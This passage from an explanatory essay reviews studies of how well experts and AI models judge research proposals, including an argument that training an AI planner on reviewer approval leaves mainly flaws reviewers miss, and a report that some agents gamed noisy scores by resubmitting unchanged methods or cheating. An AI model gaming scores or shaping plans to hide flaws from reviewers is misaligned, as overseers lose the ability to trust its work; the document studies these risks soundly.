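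For seven of the behaviours, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea every time. The comparison favours the AI, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The experiments showed which of the AI's methods worked, so nobody had to predict this.

### When the planner learns what gets approved

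Training an AI planner on reviewers' approval changes what it produces. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this is a danger even if the AI has no wish to deceive anyone. The training teaches the AI to avoid errors that reviewers catch, so the errors that remain are mainly ones they are unlikely to notice.

A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 proposals, of which 900 are sound and 100 leave out a difficult but necessary step. The reviewer doesn't notice the omission, but it makes a proposal look shorter and cheaper. As a result, 20% of the flawed proposals look excellent, compared with 2% of the sound ones, so 20 flawed proposals and 18 sound ones look excellent. A reviewer who picks a proposal at random has a 10% chance of getting a flawed one. If the reviewer picks one that looks excellent,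 the chance is 20/38, or about 53%.

The example depends on the flaw making a proposal more attractive. If flawed and sound proposals looked excellent equally often, the chance that an excellent-looking proposal was flawed would stay at 10%. If sound proposals usually looked better, choosing by appearance would lower that chance. In the original example, a critic who exposed half of the 20 attractive but flawed proposals would reduce it to 10/28, or about 36%.

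Omissions may well make a plan more attractive, since people in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues tended to prefer plans with fewer and shorter steps. A principal can select for such omissions without training anything, by asking an agent to revise a plan until it looks simple enough.

Measured scores don't remove the problem entirely. Chen and colleagues note that the AI's best result was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, and the highest score is usually partly luck. Some agents exploited the noise by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. The researchers detected and excluded various kinds of cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. They could check the winners on fresh tests, which someone approving an untried plan can't do.

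Bowkis and colleagues worry most about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people tend to misjudge in the same direction. In most of science, later experiments expose such errors, but a mistaken conclusion that a powerful AI is safe might be discovered only after the AI is released. They add that ten papers could each suggest that a model is safe and all be wrong because they share an unnoticed assumption.

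### Research ideas before and after somebody tried them

Two studies from 2025 tested whether experts can judge proposals for research into language models. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) started with ideas from an earlier study, some written by human researchers and others by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers in that earlier study had scored the AI's ideas higher.

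Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen, without revealing whether a human or an AI had written it. The researchers carried out 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, spending an average of 103 hours on each, and wrote a short paper on the results of each one. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, reviewed the papers and code. The table shows their average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

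| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, reviewers expected the AI's ideas to be clearly more effective than the human ones. Afterwards, the AI's ideas scored lower on all four measures. With only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance, but the scores of the AI's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure. On most measures, an idea's score beforehand was only weakly related to its score afterwards.

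The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. When they had only a proposal, they often assumed that the method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. When they had a finished project, they noticed that it lacked a comparison with stronger methods, used too much computing time or had an unsuitable measure of success. Some of these weaknesses were already present in the proposals, much like the missing card transfer.

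One cause was how the ideas were carried out. Six of the AI's ideas called for people to evaluate the results, and the researchers used automatic evaluation instead to save time and money. One reviewer had praised such an idea because native speakers would take part. But when Si and colleagues left those six out, the scores of the AI's ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. The AI's plans had promised work that was impractical in the available time, and human authors were better at keeping their proposals realistic.

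The study doesn't show that the experts could have written better proposals than the ones they approved. All the ideas were about prompting language models, and the AI it used is now outdated. Still, the reviewers were specialists with no obvious reason to favour the AI's ideas, and their early scores overrated the AI's proposals in particular, which is the error that matters most for plan approval.

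### Predicting which idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave experts the simpler task of judging which of two ideas had done better on a set of benchmarks. They took the pairs from published papers and removed the results from the descriptions. Twenty-five experts judged 45 pairs in their own research areas, with five experts per pair and about nine minutes per judgement.

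The majority of the five experts chose the better idea 48.9% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. Even the best expert on each topic, whom the researchers picked after seeing the results, averaged only 60%. With so few pairs, the majority's true success rate could be from about 35% to 63%. Wen and colleagues also describe these pairs as challenging. The experts did worse when the losing idea contained more complicated mathematics, which apparently impressed them.

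Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. Wen and colleagues compare this with the agreement between NeurIPS reviewers, but five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time. The result is a reason to be cautious about Leike's conference example, because experts can agree fairly often and still predict what works no better than chance.

Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for related papers. It got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right, and 77% of the full set of 1,585. Models without this training scored about 50%, but their test was stricter than the experts'. They had to choose the correct idea both before and after the researchers reversed the order of the pair, and random guessing would succeed both times in only a quarter of cases.

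So the descriptions contained information that could help predict success, and most of the experts did not find it in nine minutes. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with a much smaller model. After training on past outcomes, the model chose the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A version that also explained its choices scored 71.4%. A principal who used the more accurate version would get a verdict but no specific flaw to investigate.

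Newer general models do better than chance without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how much a proposed change would improve or worsen a machine learning program. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes and accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). If quality and prediction errors both follow bell curves, the change this model ranks highest will have, on average, 70% (√R²) of the best change's advantage over an average one, which is useful for deciding what to try first. However, half of the changes came from prompts that asked for a change for the worse, so the test may have been easier than judging only proposals intended as improvements.

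An AI that proposes an experiment may have no special insight into whether it will work. In *rTaste* (2026), six leading models read a recent paper, proposed small follow-up experiments and predicted which would succeed. The models' predictions were not measurably better with their own reading and searching than when they saw only the paper and the written proposals. *HindSight* (2026) compared AI-generated ideas with papers that researchers published later, and found that AI judges overvalued ideas that sounded novel and undervalued those that anticipated real trends.

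The ability to run experiments makes a large difference. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts open-ended research problems with a fixed amount of computing time. A separate AI ran the experiments they designed, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert on each problem to reach the same score.

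Predicting the results was harder. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 of these experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. So far, the models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four problems, two models became roughly half as efficient, although four problems are too few to rule out chance. Both models then built their own tests in almost every run, but the tests built by the older model, Claude Opus 4.5, often predicted the real score poorly.
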